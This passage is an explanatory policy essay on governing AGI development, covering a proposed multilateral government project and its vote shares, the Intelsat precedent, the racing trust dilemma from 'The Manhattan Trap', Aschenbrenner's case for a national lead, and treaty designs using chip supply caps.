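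The note argues for governments over companies because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore one. It argues for several governments over one because the others could resist if a member became authoritarian. It would leave out most non-democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power to a global body. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

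Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Suppose country A has 40 votes, and B and C have 30 each. If countries instead had one vote per million people, A could use AI to add 40 million digital citizens to its population of 40 million. It would then have 80 of 140 votes and could outvote the others together. Fixed shares prevent this, although they could become very unfair as real populations change. The size of the majority required also matters. If decisions need 51 votes, any two countries can outvote the third. If they need 70, A can block any decision, because B and C have only 60 votes between them, while A needs just one of them to pass its own.

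The satellite organisation Intelsat gives some reason for hope. The United States had the best technology and started in 1964 with about 61% of the votes, but it gave up its majority under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, which capped every member at 40%. However, AGI might give a leading country the power to ignore its partners, which satellites did not.

The weakest part of the proposal is its offer to countries outside the project. They would get large benefits and "credible reassurances" that the project wouldn't later violate their sovereignty. If the project became as powerful as Forethought fears, it could break that promise without consequences, and outsiders would know this from the start. China, for example, would have a strong reason to race, steal the model or sabotage the project. The reassurance would be more believable if outsiders received something they could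 keep, such as their own chips and inspectors inside the project.

Moving AGI development from companies to governments also removes a check. Forethought considers a private company the least likely builder to become a world government, because the company's own government is stronger and can intervene. A government project has no such overseer at home. In a multilateral project, partner governments take on that role, but they may be weaker.

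### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government would race because it thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have reason to attack before it succeeds, and haste makes the developers more likely to lose control of the system. Success is dangerous too, because whoever ran the project could use a system capable of overpowering every foreign army to overpower the legislature, courts and voters at home.

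They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the others would too. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 1 |

The country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Inspections can raise that confidence, so an agreement is possible. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and inspections would no longer give the country a reason to hold back.

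The disagreement about racing is largely about whether winning is worth 3 or 5, and the answer may differ between a country and its ruler. Citizens might lose their freedom if their government won, so for them winning could be worth 3. A president or general who expected to control the system might value it at 5 and tell the public that national security required racing. Domestic checks on leaders make international agreements easier because they reduce what a leader can personally gain from winning.

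Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence will be decisive and that an authoritarian state that got it first could dominate everyone permanently. He argues that only a clear lead by the United States and its allies can prevent this. A lead would also make development safer, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem, which a country only two months ahead can't do. On his view, a democracy gains nothing by holding back if rivals are already racing and nobody can verify a promise to stop.

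Aschenbrenner's argument for a national lead is strong as long as verification is poor. The best historical evidence for it is that America had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to rule the world. However, America had few bombs at first and needed many people to build and deliver them, and its president had to face an election in 1948. AI could remove the need for most of those people. The argument also doesn't justify unchecked control by the officials who run the project. Congress could fund a fast national project and still require several institutions to approve each use of the finished system. Approval would probably take days or weeks out of a lead that he wants to last years.

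### An actor strong enough to leave

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which gave other countries time to decide what to do, but no response they were willing to use would have stopped it. A country that was ahead of everyone in AI would be much harder to restrain than North Korea, which was poor and isolated.

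Such a country will stay in an agreement if it values what its partners provide more than what it could gain alone. At present, its partners could provide the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes those machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The partners could agree in advance to cut off supplies to any member that left.

The threat becomes weaker as the leader's advantage grows. Suppose the leader can't get new chips after it leaves, and its former partners double their total computing power every year. They would catch up in one year if it left with twice their computing power, but they would need about 3.3 years if it left with ten times as much. By then, the leader might have used AI to build its own chip industry or to disable theirs.

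A treaty can't restrain a country that no longer needs anything from the other members, so it has to keep any member from getting that far ahead. It could cap each member's share of the world's AI chips, have inspectors count the chips, and stop deliveries to any member that reached the cap. The leading country would have to accept this while it still needed its partners' chips, and its government would have to explain to voters why it had agreed to a smaller lead than it could have had.
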